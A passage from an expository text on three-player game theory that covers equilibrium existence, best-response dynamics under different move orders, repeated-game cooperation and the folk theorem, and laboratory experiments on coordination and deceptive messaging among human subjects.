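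Random choices produce an equilibrium here only if player 2 can link the choices at A and B. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if each player picks a whole stationary plan at random. With the payoffs above, player 1 goes to A with probability 1/3, and player 3 goes from C to B with probability 1/12. Player 2 plans to go on from both A and B with probability 2/29, and otherwise plans to stop at both. Boros and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium if player 2 must choose independently at A and at B, whether the players make their random choices once before the game or again at every visit.

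The example narrowly misses the conditions under which an equilibrium is known to exist. The 2025 paper by Boros, Gurvich and Makino proves that a pure stationary equilibrium exists whenever each player controls a single position, but here one player, player 2, controls two. It also proves existence when everyone ranks endless play last and there are at most three end points, but here players 1 and 3 both prefer endless play to two of the end points. The 2016 paper conjectures that some game with more than three end points has no equilibrium even though everyone ranks endless play last. The 2025 paper, which shares two of its authors, conjectures that no such game exists.

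Butyrin and colleagues found a second three-player game with no pure stationary equilibrium. It has two end points and three separate loops, and players may rank endless play in one loop above endless play in another. The game disproves the conjecture that in any game without such an equilibrium, at least two players each prefer some endless outcome to at least two end points, because only player 2 does here. If the players rank all endless play equally, the game has an equilibrium, so it does not refute the conjecture for games with a single endless outcome.

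### Revising choices in a fixed or random order

Players who do not look ahead may still reach an equilibrium through *best-response adjustment*, in which they start at some profile and take turns switching to their best response to the others' current choices. A player who is already best responding stays put. If the game has a potential, play reaches a pure equilibrium in any order that keeps giving everyone turns. In other games, whether play reaches one can depend on the order.

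Heinrich and colleagues give a 2×2×2 example with a single pure equilibrium. Writing H and T for each player's two choices, the equilibrium is (H, T, H), and play starts one step away from it, at (H, H, H). If the players take turns in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, this happens:

| Turn | Player | Profile after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (T, H, H) |
| 2 | 2 | (T, T, H) |
| 3 | 3 | (T, T, T) |
| 4 | 1 | (T, T, T), no change |
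| 5 | 2 | (T, H, T) |
| 6 | 3 | (T, H, H) |
| 7 | 1 | (T, H, H), no change |

Turn 8 repeats turn 2, so play cycles forever. Once per cycle, at (T, T, H), play is one move from the equilibrium. Player 1 would switch to heads and end the process, but it is player 3's turn, and player 3 switches to tails. By the time player 1 moves, switching to heads no longer raises player 1's payoff.

If chance picks the next player every time, play eventually reaches the equilibrium. At (T, T, H), players 1 and 3 both want to switch and are equally likely to switch first. If player 1 does, play reaches the equilibrium, so each visit has an even chance of leading straight there. Changing the fixed order to 1, 3, 2 also works. Player 3 has no reason to switch at (T, H, H), player 2 then moves play to (T, T, H), and player 1 switches on the fourth turn to reach the equilibrium.

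In the ring where each player wants to match the next, the order of moves can determine whether play reaches a pure equilibrium. From (H, H, T), the order 1, 2, 3 keeps play on this game's cycle of six profiles forever, with a total payoff of 1 instead of the 3 in either pure equilibrium. Play cycles because each player copies the coin of the player who moves next, who then turns it over. In the order 1, 3, 2, each player copies the coin that the previous player has just set, so all three coins soon match.

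Someone who controls the order of moves can therefore choose the outcome. From (H, H, T), letting player 3 move leads to all heads, while letting player 2 and then player 1 move leads to all tails. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery et al., 2023) shows that this power is common in games with many players. In all but a small fraction of random games with a pure equilibrium and enough players, best responses can lead from any non-equilibrium profile to any pure equilibrium, depending on the order of moves.

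### How often a fixed order fails

Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, counted the arrow patterns on the cube for which a fixed order settles from every starting profile. Of the 4,096 patterns, 3,134 have a pure equilibrium, and 2,870 settle:

| Pure equilibria | Patterns | Settle from every start in a fixed order | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
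| 1 | 2,232 | 1,984 | 248 |
| 2 | 844 | 828 | 16 |
| 3 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3,134 | 2,870 | 264 |

In 8.4% of the patterns that have an equilibrium, play in a fixed order can cycle forever from at least one starting point. The order of moves does not change the equilibria themselves, but it can change whether play reaches them. Wiese and Heinrich's remark that other orders would not change their results is therefore true only of the equilibria.

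With a random order, all 3,134 patterns settle from every start. Play could fail to settle only if it entered a *trap*, a group of profiles that contains no equilibrium and that no best response leaves. A trap must contain a cycle of arrows, and every corner of a cube that is off a cycle is next to a corner on it. If a corner is outside the trap, the arrow between it and the cycle must point into the trap, since no arrow leads out, so that corner cannot be an equilibrium. A 2×2×2 game without ties therefore cannot have both a trap and a pure equilibrium.

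The gap between the two orders widens as players get more choices. In a fixed order, play loops once the same player faces the same choices by the others a second time, because everything after that repeats. If there are q combinations of the others' choices, a repeat typically occurs after about √q rounds, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. The chance of hitting an equilibrium in each round is about 1/q, so the chance of ever reaching one is roughly 1/√q. Heinrich and colleagues prove this, up to factors that grow more slowly. For three players with m choices each, q is m², so the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/m.

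The proof gives upper and lower bounds, but for three players the upper bound is below 100% only when each player has more than fifty choices. For smaller games, the evidence comes from simulations and exact counts. According to Wiese and Heinrich's formula, 48% of random three-player games with two choices each have a single equilibrium that players moving in a fixed order reach from every starting point. The share is 25% with three choices each and under 3% with ten.

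When Heinrich and colleagues simulated random order with three or more players, by contrast, play reached an equilibrium in almost every game that had one, so the success rate soon approached 63%, the share of large random games that have a pure equilibrium. They also tried repeating a fixed sequence that included some random extra turns. In three-player games, longer sequences reached an equilibrium more often, but took longer on average to do so.

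Random and fixed orders lead to different outcomes only when there are at least three players. With two players, a random order only adds delays, because a player who gets two turns in a row does nothing on the second. The players pass through the same profiles as they would if they alternated, but take about twice as long. The chance of reaching an equilibrium is therefore the same in either order. It approaches √(π/m) as the number of choices per player, m, grows, and is about 17% with 100 choices each.

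*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) has since proved much of what the simulations suggested. In about 98.7% of three-player games that have a pure equilibrium and very many choices, best responses can lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every equilibrium, so a random order reaches an equilibrium from any start. The exceptions fall from about 1.3% of games with three players to about 0.002% with four. *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) covers games with ties. When there are many players with two choices each, a random order almost always reaches a pure equilibrium before it enters a trap, although the game may contain many traps.

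Players can reach an equilibrium without anyone drawing lots for the next turn. Johnston and colleagues point to a rule under which every player, in each round, independently either switches to a best response or stays put, each with some fixed probability. Eventually, the players will happen to move one at a time along a path to an equilibrium, if there is one. The researchers expect the time this takes to grow exponentially, so it may be very long in large games.

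No rule this simple can succeed in every game. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved this for rules in which players know only their own preferences and the last round's choices. With three players, the result applies when each has at least three choices. The proof uses a cycle of profiles, as in the ring game, where exactly one player wants to switch at each profile. The other two cannot tell this game from one in which that player is also content and the profile is the only equilibrium. They would have to stay put in that game, so they must also stay put on the cycle, and play never leaves it. With three choices each, the game can also have an equilibrium outside the cycle, which the players then never reach.

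## Cooperation when the game is repeated

Players who meet repeatedly can base their choices on earlier rounds, so a player who gains by withholding in one round may lose by it in later ones. How much the later loss counts depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead δ² times, and so on. The discount factor can also be the probability that another round follows, in which case δ = 0.9 describes a game that lasts ten rounds on average.

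Under a *trigger strategy*, a player keeps to an agreement until somebody breaks it, then plays their part of a one-shot equilibrium forever. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) showed that sufficiently patient players can use this threat to support any outcome that gives everyone more than that equilibrium does. The threat is credible because no player gains by being the only one to deviate from the equilibrium.

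In the contribution game with equal returns of 0.6, a player who withholds while the others contribute gains 0.4 once and then loses 0.8 in every later round. The discounted losses total 0.8δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0.4 when δ is at least 1/3, so fairly impatient players can sustain full contribution.

Repetition can also make play predictable in a game with no pure equilibrium. In the ring game, the players can rotate through (H, H, H), (H, H, T) and (H, T, T), so that each of them gets 0 once every three rounds and 1 otherwise. If anyone departs from the rotation, they all toss fair coins from then on and average 1/2 each. A player whose turn it is to get 0 can take 1 instead, but then gives up a certain payoff of 1 in each of the next two rounds. The rotation is an equilibrium if δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 2, which means δ must be above about 0.81. Each player averages 2/3, as in the lottery over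 efficient profiles, but without a mediator.

### Unequal returns

With returns of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the one-shot equilibrium gives payoffs of (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) and full contribution gives (2.6, 1.1, 0.2). A threat to return to the one-shot equilibrium cannot sustain full contribution at any discount factor, because player 3 gets 0.4 in that equilibrium and only 0.2 under full contribution.

Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 always pay and player 3 pays every other round. Average payoffs are then (2.0, 0.75, 0.5), the same as when player 3 tossed a coin in the one-shot game. Player 1 pays in any case. The other two are tempted in these rounds:

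| Who is tempted, and when | Gain now | Later rounds: agreement minus one-shot equilibrium | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2, when all three pay | 0.3 | −0.3, +0.4, −0.3, +0.4, … | 0.903 |
| Player 2, when player 3 does not pay | 0.3 | +0.4, −0.3, +0.4, −0.3, … | 0.750 |
| Player 3, when all three pay | 0.6 | +0.4, −0.2, +0.4, −0.2, … | 0.823 |

The top row determines how large δ must be. Player 2 has just had a round with three payers, and the next round, with only two, gives player 2 less than the one-shot equilibrium would. Player 2 keeps to the agreement only if (0.4δ² − 0.3δ)/(1 − δ²) ≥ 0.3. This simplifies to 7δ² − 3δ − 3 ≥ 0, so δ must be at least (3 + √93)/14, or about 0.90. The players must therefore expect the game to last more than ten rounds on average.

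They can cooperate with less patience if a fair public coin toss at the start of each round decides whether player 3 pays. Player 2 then always expects 0.75 from the next round, compared with 0.7 after a breakdown, and player 3 expects 0.5, compared with 0.4. Both need δ ≥ 6/7, or about 0.857. A biased coin would require more patience from player 3 if it favoured payment and from player 2 if it favoured withholding, so a fair coin is best.

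### A harsher punishment

Player 3 would accept less than 0.4 per round if the alternative were worse. The other two players can hold player 3 down to 0 by both withholding their contributions. This is player 3's *minimax* payoff, the lowest that the others can impose on a player who responds as well as possible. The minimax payoff is also 0 for player 2, and it is 0.2 for player 1, who can always contribute alone. Every player gets more than their minimax payoff when all three contribute.

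The obstacle is player 1, who loses 0.2 by withholding in each round of the punishment and so needs a reason to go along. Suppose that after any deviation nobody pays for five rounds, after which everyone pays again, and that any deviation during the five rounds restarts the count. If player 1 pays during the punishment, it gains 0.2 but further delays the return to rounds worth 2.6, which leaves it worse off at any discount factor relevant here.

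Player 3 now gains 0.6 by withholding once and loses 0.2 in each of the next five rounds. This loss deters player 3 if δ is at least about 0.83. Full contribution therefore takes less patience than the alternating agreement did, even though player 3 would have refused to agree to it, since it pays player 3 only 0.2 a round and the one-shot equilibrium would pay 0.4. Longer punishments reduce the required δ further, but never below 0.75, where even a permanent loss of 0.2 a round would only just offset the gain of 0.6.

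The arithmetic is simpler if nobody gains by contributing alone, because then the one-shot equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) studies such games with players who differ in their endowments (how much they can contribute) and in how productive their contributions are. Full cooperation is possible exactly when each player's net cost of contributing is at most δ times what that player receives from the others' contributions.

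One example in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) has three players whose contributions are multiplied by 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1 and then shared equally. With equal endowments, sustaining full cooperation requires δ ≥ 0.45. Dividing the same total endowment roughly 51:26:23 lowers the requirement to 0.24, the minimum for these players. If δ is 0.3, a more unequal division of about 59:33:8 raises the group's total payoff from 2.03 to 2.17 and only just keeps everyone cooperating. Unequal endowments help here because the more productive players receive more. In an experiment reported in the paper, cooperation quickly broke down when endowments and productivity were misaligned.

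### The folk theorem

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, generalize the harsher punishment. They consider payoffs that the players can reach on average by mixing profiles over time, and that give each player more than their minimax payoff. With three or more players, any such payoffs are the average payoffs of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if δ is close enough to 1 and the set of reachable payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, which means that after any history, even one with a deviation, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists knew a version without this credibility requirement long before anyone published it, hence the name "folk theorem".

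The proof uses three phases:

1. Everyone plays the agreement.
2. If player j deviates, the others hold j to the minimax payoff for long enough to wipe out the gain.
3. Play then moves permanently to an outcome that gives each punisher a small bonus but gives j none.

If a punisher deviates in the second or third phase, the punishment restarts with that player as its target, and that player loses the bonus. Punishing another player may lower the punisher's own payoff, but only for a fixed number of rounds, while the bonus lasts forever, so a sufficiently patient punisher keeps punishing.

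With two players, no bonus is necessary, because each can hold the other to the minmax payoff at the same time, and both then want to get the punishment over with. With three, there may be no strategy profile that holds everyone to their minmax payoffs at once. The contribution game largely avoids this problem, because "nobody pays" comes close to holding all three players to those payoffs and the return to full contribution rewards player 1 well enough.

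The condition on dimensions is needed because the bonuses must raise the punishers' payoffs without also raising the deviator's. The contribution game meets it because each player's payment changes the three payoffs in a different direction: (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) for player 1's, (1.2, −0.3, 0.4) for player 2's and (1.2, 0.7, −0.6) for player 3's. Combinations of the three fill a three-dimensional region.

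### Three players with identical payoffs

Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which repeated play cannot sustain every feasible payoff above the minimax. Three players each show one side of a coin, and each gets 1 if all the coins match and 0 otherwise. Players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 to 0 by showing different sides, and the game is symmetric, so the minimax payoff is 0 for everyone. Yet every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives each player an average payoff of at least 1/4, the expected payoff in a single round when all three toss fair coins.

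To see why, consider any set of mixed choices. At least two of the three players must show the same side with probability at least 1/2 each, so the third player can show that side and win with probability at least 1/4. Let w be the lowest payoff in any equilibrium. In the first round of that equilibrium, some player can get at least 1/4 by deviating, and afterwards gets at least w because every continuation is also an equilibrium. So w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4 for every δ below 1.

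The players all receive the same payoff, so they cannot punish one player while rewarding the other two. Problems also arise when only two of the three players have identical payoffs. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) cites an example of this by Benoit and Krishna.

Abreu and colleagues prove that the theorem does not need full dimension, only that no two players have *equivalent* payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number turns one into the other. For example, if the three players' payoffs always add up to the same total, they lie in a plane and so lack full dimension, but they can still meet the weaker condition.

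The weaker condition works because a Nash equilibrium only has to deter one deviator at a time. Each player must have a punishment outcome that they like less than the outcomes used to punish the others. Abreu and colleagues show that such a set of outcomes exists exactly when no two players are equivalent, provided nobody is indifferent among all the profiles. They also show that the condition is necessary in games where no two players can be pushed to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time.

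For games that fail it, they report a result by Quan Wen, in which a player's floor is the lowest payoff the group can impose when any player with equivalent payoffs may be the one to respond. In the matching game, this floor is the 1/4 that Fudenberg and Maskin found.

Players with identical payoffs may still have different interests if they enter and leave the game at different times. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2023) studies players whose lifetimes partly overlap. Suppose that each of three players lives through three stretches of play, joins one stretch after the previous player, and values each stretch half as much as the one before. If the coins match in only one stretch out of every three, the player who joins at the start of that stretch averages 4/7 over a lifetime, while those who joined one and two stretches earlier average 2/7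 and 1/7. The paper describes which payoffs are reachable in such games, but not which can arise in equilibrium.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it. In the contribution game, playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and other equilibria are far worse. If everybody pays in one round out of ten and nobody pays in the other nine, the average payoffs are (0.26, 0.11, 0.02). These exceed the minimax payoffs of (0.2, 0, 0), so sufficiently patient players can end up in an equilibrium with an average total payoff of 0.39 per round, compared with 1.3 in the one-shot equilibrium.

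Even players with identical interests can end up with a worse outcome than they could reach together. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) starts from a two-player game in which both players get 2 if they both make one choice, 1 if they both make the other, and 0 if their choices differ. Both players getting 1 in every round is an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game.

Aumann and Sorin then look for conditions that rule this out. Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton that remembers only a limited number of recent moves. A player can pretend to be the automaton that always makes the better choice, and the other, once convinced, does best by matching it. Every pure equilibrium of a long enough game then has payoffs close to 2. The argument requires two players and one outcome that both like best, so it does not cover the unequal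 contribution game, in which each player would most like a different profile. Aumann and Sorin note that with several efficient outcomes, there will generally be no pure equilibrium at all.

### Renegotiating the punishment

If a punishment hurts everyone, the players have a reason to call it off. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who believe in cooperation enough to agree on it at the start will not give it up just because one of them once cheated. But a player who expects forgiveness has no reason not to cheat. Both threats used so far have this problem, because all three players prefer the coin-toss agreement to the one-shot equilibrium, and they prefer full contribution to five rounds in which nobody contributes.

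Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no continuation of it, after any history, is better for every player than another continuation. Their paper covers two-player games, in which a good punishment makes the cheater suffer without hurting the victim. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of the sufficient conditions and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter.

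The unequal contribution game has such punishments. Let the players follow the coin-toss agreement, and make anyone who cheats do penance for one round:

| Situation | Who pays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal round | Players 1 and 2, and player 3 half the time | 2.0, 0.75, 0.5 on average |
| After player 2 cheats | Players 1 and 2 | 1.4, 0.4, 0.8 |
| After player 3 cheats | Players 1 and 3 | 1.4, 1.4, −0.2 |

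A cheater who refuses to do penance must do it in the next round instead. Player 3 gains 0.6 by withholding and expects to lose 0.7 in the next round, while player 2 gains 0.3 and expects to lose 0.35. Both therefore comply if δ is at least 6/7, the same requirement as under the permanent threat. This time the players do not all want to forgive, because players 2 and 3 each benefit from the other's penance.

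Another reply is that players can punish proposals to forgive. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) models two players who sometimes get the chance to propose a new plan. If one proposes to end a punishment that hurts both, the other can refuse, and the equilibrium then rewards the player who refused and penalizes the one who proposed. Some bad outcomes can therefore survive as threats, though not all of those the folk theorem allows.

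With three players, two may renegotiate without the third, so Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own concepts are the right ones for more than two players. The folk theorem also ignores joint deviations, and the strategies in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof continue unchanged when several players deviate at once. In a repeated coalitional prisoner's dilemma, such strategies would let any pair switch to Y repeatedly for 16 each. The players can deter this by punishing joint deviations too. If everyone plays Y after a pair defects, each member of the pair gains 8 once and loses 4 in every later round, so the pair doesn't gain by defecting when δ is at least 2/3.

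### When deviations are hard to see

The analysis so far assumes that every player sees every choice. Suppose instead that players using the coin-toss agreement and the permanent threat see an accidental shortfall with probability e in each round and cannot tell it from cheating. Each false alarm ends cooperation, so the agreement survives a round with probability 1 − e, and the requirement becomes δ(1 − e) ≥ 6/7. An error rate of 5% raises the minimum discount factor from 0.857 to 0.902. If the error rate is above 1/7, or about 14%, no discount factor is high enough.

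Patience does not restore the payoffs either. If punishment is permanent, an accident eventually triggers it, and extremely patient players average little more than the one-shot equilibrium payoff. Temporary punishments do better, but they may still leave a permanent loss. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) gives an example with two firms that observe only a market price, which is more likely to be high when they restrict output. The firms' equilibrium payoffs stay a fixed distance below the efficient level however patient they are.

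With a third player, it can be unclear who cheated. If the players in the contribution game see only the total, a missing unit could be player 2's or player 3's. The permanent threat still works because it hurts both, but the one-round penance does not, because it rewards one of them for the other's cheating. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a folk theorem for games with noisy public information. It holds roughly when the information lets players statistically distinguish one deviator from another.

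In larger groups, players may deal only with their neighbours and hear about others second-hand. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) extends a result that the economist Marie Laclau proved for four players to any number of players.

### A known last round

These arguments all require that another round always be possible. If the players know which round is the last, they play a one-shot equilibrium in it. The unequal contribution game has only one such equilibrium, so nothing done in the next-to-last round can affect the last. The players therefore have no reason to cooperate in the next-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

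Fudenberg and Maskin show that a little doubt about what type of player the others are can restore cooperation. Suppose there is a small probability that each player is a loyal type, who keeps to the agreement until someone breaks it and then reverts to the one-shot equilibrium. An ordinary player then has something to lose by cheating early, but the game may have to be very long. If that probability is 10% for each player, the reasoning in their proof guarantees the coin-toss agreement only until about 3,400 rounds before the end. This number is large because player 2 gains just 0.05 a round from cooperating, and the proof relies on the 1% chance that both of the other players are loyal.

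*Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows that deposits held in escrow can support cooperation in games with a fixed number of rounds, and that two rounds are enough in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for a wide range of payoffs. In one of its examples, a public good with any number of contributors, the players can use a gentler punishment than a return to the one-shot equilibrium, though it deters less.

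## Laboratory experiments with three players

The predictions so far assume that players reason well and expect the others to do the same. Experimenters can test these predictions with people who play for money, and can control who talks to whom. Most of the experiments below match anonymous strangers, which prevents reputation and revenge from affecting play.

### The ring game with full and partial information

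The only equilibrium of the ring game is for all three players to toss fair coins. Earlier experiments on other games whose only equilibrium is mixed had tended to reject that equilibrium as a description of what people do. But Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000), in *An experimental study of information and mixed-strategy play*, could not reject it for the ring game when subjects knew everybody's payoffs and saw everybody's choices.

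An even split between heads and tails would not be enough to support this result. Players who kept moving around the cycle of six efficient profiles would also each play heads half the time, but players 1 and 2 would match in four of the six. In the mixed equilibrium they match only half the time, because their choices are independent. Mukherji and colleagues therefore developed tests of independence in the 1994 version of the study.

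The researchers also wanted to know how people might find the equilibrium. Under *sophisticated Bayesian learning*, each player initially knows only their own payoffs and has beliefs about the others'. The players choose an equilibrium given those beliefs, observe everyone's choices, rule out payoffs inconsistent with those choices, and repeat. This process converges to a Nash equilibrium, but players must process a lot of information. Mukherji and Runkle (2000) tested this process in *Learning to Be Unpredictable* by letting some subjects see every choice but not the others' payoffs.

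The two versions of the research differ on subjects who saw every choice but did not know the others' payoffs. In the 1994 version, these subjects' average play matched the equilibrium, and play departed from it only when subjects had limited information about both choices and payoffs. In the 2000 papers, subjects who did not know the others' payoffs failed to play the equilibrium, which suggests that they did not use sophisticated Bayesian learning. The later result probably deserves more weight, but the reversal shows that the evidence on this condition is fragile. In both versions, people play the equilibrium with full information and depart from it when they know too little.

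The subjects with less information fitted the equilibrium less closely. This is evidence against the objection that subjects chose as if tossing a coin only because they were confused, since in that case the less informed subjects should have fitted at least as well.

Some theories of learning predict that players of the ring game will instead drift towards its efficient profiles. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, observed something similar in a different game, which resembles rock-paper-scissors or matching pennies. Even without coordinating signals, average play over time came close to a correlated equilibrium more efficient than the only Nash equilibrium. In the ring game with full information, play seems to have moved away from the efficient profiles.

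### Team matching pennies with time to talk

In team matching pennies, players 1 and 2 need to agree on a side without letting player 3 find out which. Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, let subjects exchange messages by computer for 15 minutes before playing. Each subject had a private chat window with each of the other two players and a third window that all three could read. They could write anything that did not identify them. Each then chose a circle or a square. If all three figures matched, players 1 and 2 earned $7.50 each. Otherwise player 3 earned $15.

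Sixty-nine groups of three people played the game once. Players were anonymous, so they could not promise to share the winnings afterwards or punish a partner who broke an agreement. Since each player could only win or lose, attitudes to risk did not affect the predictions.

The table compares the results with the predictions, including those of the coalition-proof lottery over the four profiles in which players 1 and 2 agree.

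| | Players 1 and 2 choose alike | Players 1 and 2 win |
|---|---|---|
| Either pure equilibrium | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 50% | 25% |
| Coalition-proof lottery | 100% | 50% |
| The same lottery with occasional errors | 86% | 43% |
| Result in 69 single plays | 86% (59) | 45% (31) |
| Result in 40 plays by experienced subjects | 98% (39) | 50% (20) |

The win rate of 45% does not differ significantly from 50%, while Moreno and Wooders reject a rate of 25% at the 0.5% significance level. They also tested whether players chose independently, as they would in any single Nash equilibrium. For a pair of players, a test statistic above 3.84 rejects independence at the 5% level. The statistic was 0.58 for players 1 and 3 and 0.02 for players 2 and 3. For players 1 and 2, the counts give a value of about 39.

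Correlation of this kind could arise even if every group played a Nash equilibrium, as long as different groups played different ones. If some groups settled on (circle, circle, square) and others on (square, square, circle), players 1 and 2 would always choose alike but never win. Moreno and Wooders therefore looked for the mixture of the three Nash equilibria that best explained the data. They rejected that mixture even after allowing players to make random errors, and the best fit required players to choose at random 54% of the time.

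The coalition-proof lottery also fails if taken literally, because players 1 and 2 should never choose different figures, and they did so in 10 groups. Moreno and Wooders assume that each player occasionally ignores their plan and picks a figure at random. The best estimate of how often this happens is 16%, and with errors at that rate the data are well within the range the lottery predicts. The match in the first column of the table doesn't support the lottery, because the error rate was estimated from those same 10 groups. The number of wins is a better test, and the lottery with errors predicts 29.5 wins, compared with 31 in the data.

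The chat transcripts show what went wrong in the 10 groups. In four, a player proposed changing the figure at the last minute, which left the partner unsure what to do. In three, a player chose a different figure from the one agreed. One player seems to have misunderstood the game, one pair ran out of time, and only one pair failed to see why they should coordinate.

In one transcript, players 1 and 2 spend most of the 15 minutes working out what player 3 will believe. They consider announcing "circle" publicly, hoping player 3 will take it for a trick. Player 3 meanwhile tells them that the best plan is to choose without letting them know. At the end, player 2 tells player 1 to pick the circle, player 1 agrees, and player 2 then picks the square by mistake. Player 3 also picks the square, so the pair would have won if player 1 had picked it too.

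Moreno and Wooders also had 60 people play three times with different partners. In their second and third plays, players 1 and 2 failed to coordinate only once in 40 attempts, and the estimated error rate fell from 15% to 3%. Experience did not make them less predictable. They chose the circle in 28 of the 39 plays in which they coordinated, when the lottery predicts about half. A player 3 who always chose the square would have lost only 11 of the 40 plays, whereas the actual players lost 20. Each player 3 had seen too few games to notice the bias. The evidence is weaker because the same people appear several times in these 40 plays, but it is still a reason to doubt that players 1 and 2 were randomizing as the theory requires.

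The lottery calls for equal probabilities, which people might choose even without strategic reasoning. Moreno and Wooders suggest that a game with unequal equilibrium probabilities would be a more demanding test.

### The coalitional prisoner's dilemma

Players 1 and 2 had no reason to deceive each other in team matching pennies, but in the coalitional prisoner's dilemma any two players have a reason to deceive the third. If two players deviate together from all X, their payoffs rise from 8 to 16 and the third player gets nothing.

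Grandjean and colleagues ran this game in Berlin in 2013 with 210 subjects, who earned a euro for each unit of payoff in one randomly selected round. Each subject played eight rounds and never met the same pair of partners twice. New groups formed within fixed sets of six people, so the statistical tests treat each set as a single observation, which leaves eight or nine observations per treatment.

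Before choosing, subjects exchanged messages in four stages. A message could only state an intention to choose X or Y. In the public treatment, each player sent the same message to both partners. In the private treatment, each player sent a separate message to each partner. A third treatment combined public and private messages, and a control group exchanged no messages.

| Treatment | Subjects | Share choosing X | How often groups reached all X | How often groups reached all Y |
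|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 54 | 22% | Almost never | More than half the time |
| Public | 48 | 65% | 50% in rounds 1–3, 63% in rounds 7–8 | 23% |
| Private | 54 | 21% | Almost never | More than half the time |
| Public and private | 54 | 15% | Almost never | More than half the time |

In every treatment except the one with only public messages, all Y became more common over time and exceeded 80% in the final rounds. Players who could send private messages, with or without public ones, were therefore no better at reaching the good equilibrium than players who could send none.

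Players did better by keeping public agreements than by breaking them. After the first round, when all three players announced X, about 80% of groups went on to reach all X. The expected payoff was therefore at least 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for a player who kept the agreement and at most 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 for one who broke it. Failing to reach an agreement did more harm than breaking one. All X became slightly less common in the middle rounds because fewer groups agreed on it.

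The next table shows the last messages subjects sent before choosing. For the two treatments with private messages, it counts the subjects who sent X to both partners and those who sent X to one and Y to the other. For the combined treatment, it includes only subjects who also announced X publicly.

| Round | Public: announces X | Private: X to both | Private: X to one, Y to the other | Combined: X to both | Combined: X to one, Y to the other |
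|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 65% | 26% | 44% | 43% |
| 2 | 90% | 48% | 39% | 37% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 33% | 52% | 20% | 46% |
| 4 | 77% | 46% | 41% | 30% | 61% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 52% | 19% | 57% |
| 6 | 83% | 35% | 52% | 22% | 61% |
| 7 | 96% | 28% | 63% | 13% | 63% |
| 8 | 94% | 30% | 54% | 20% | 52% |

When they could, about half of the subjects told one partner X and the other Y, which meant lying to one of them. This often succeeded in recruiting one partner and deceiving the other. In about a third of the groups in the private treatment, exactly two players exchanged at least one Y message. In the first five rounds, the third player in more than half of those groups was the only one to choose X and got nothing. That share later fell to about 40%, as third players became harder to deceive.

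Few subjects told both partners Y, which is never better than telling only one. Success with both would lead to all Y and a payoff of 4, whereas success with one can lead to 16. Some subjects may have sent these messages because they preferred to tell the truth.

Coalition-proof equilibrium correctly predicts all Y in the two treatments with private messages but fails in the public treatment, where pairs had no way to make a plan. Subjects could send only messages of a fixed form, so they could not argue, explain themselves or threaten, which limits how far the result extends. Grandjean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Marco Castillo and Gregory Leo in which subjects could chat freely in public and in private, and some of them also used the chat to organize deviations.

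### Trust in messages that should carry no information

Subjects who could send private messages ended up at the all-Y outcome but, contrary to the theory, they did not ignore the messages they received. In the early rounds, subjects who had received only X messages chose X about 80% of the time, as often as in the public treatment. More than a third still chose X in the final rounds.

Grandjean and colleagues also paid subjects for accurately estimating how likely each partner was to choose X. A Y message from a partner lowered this estimate by about 29 percentage points in the private treatment, 38 in the combined treatment and 41 in the public one. When two players had told each other X privately, each initially believed the other. Their trust declined with experience, but in the final rounds they still put the probability that the other would choose X at close to 50% on average.

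Such a belief does not justify choosing X. If each partner independently chooses X with probability 1/2, X yields 2 on average and Y yields 9. X is the better choice only when that probability is above about 80%. Most subjects seem to have understood this, since more than 80% of choices in each treatment were best responses to the stated beliefs.

Messages also influenced choices in a way that subjects' stated beliefs cannot explain. Among subjects who gave a moderately high probability that both partners would choose X, those who had seen a Y message were more likely to choose Y than those who had not, by about 30 percentage points with private messages only and about 50 in the other two treatments. Perhaps some people who had received only X messages did not want to let down partners who might be sincere. Alternatively, cautious subjects may have stated beliefs closer to 50% than they really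 held, which would hide differences in trust. Grandjean and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

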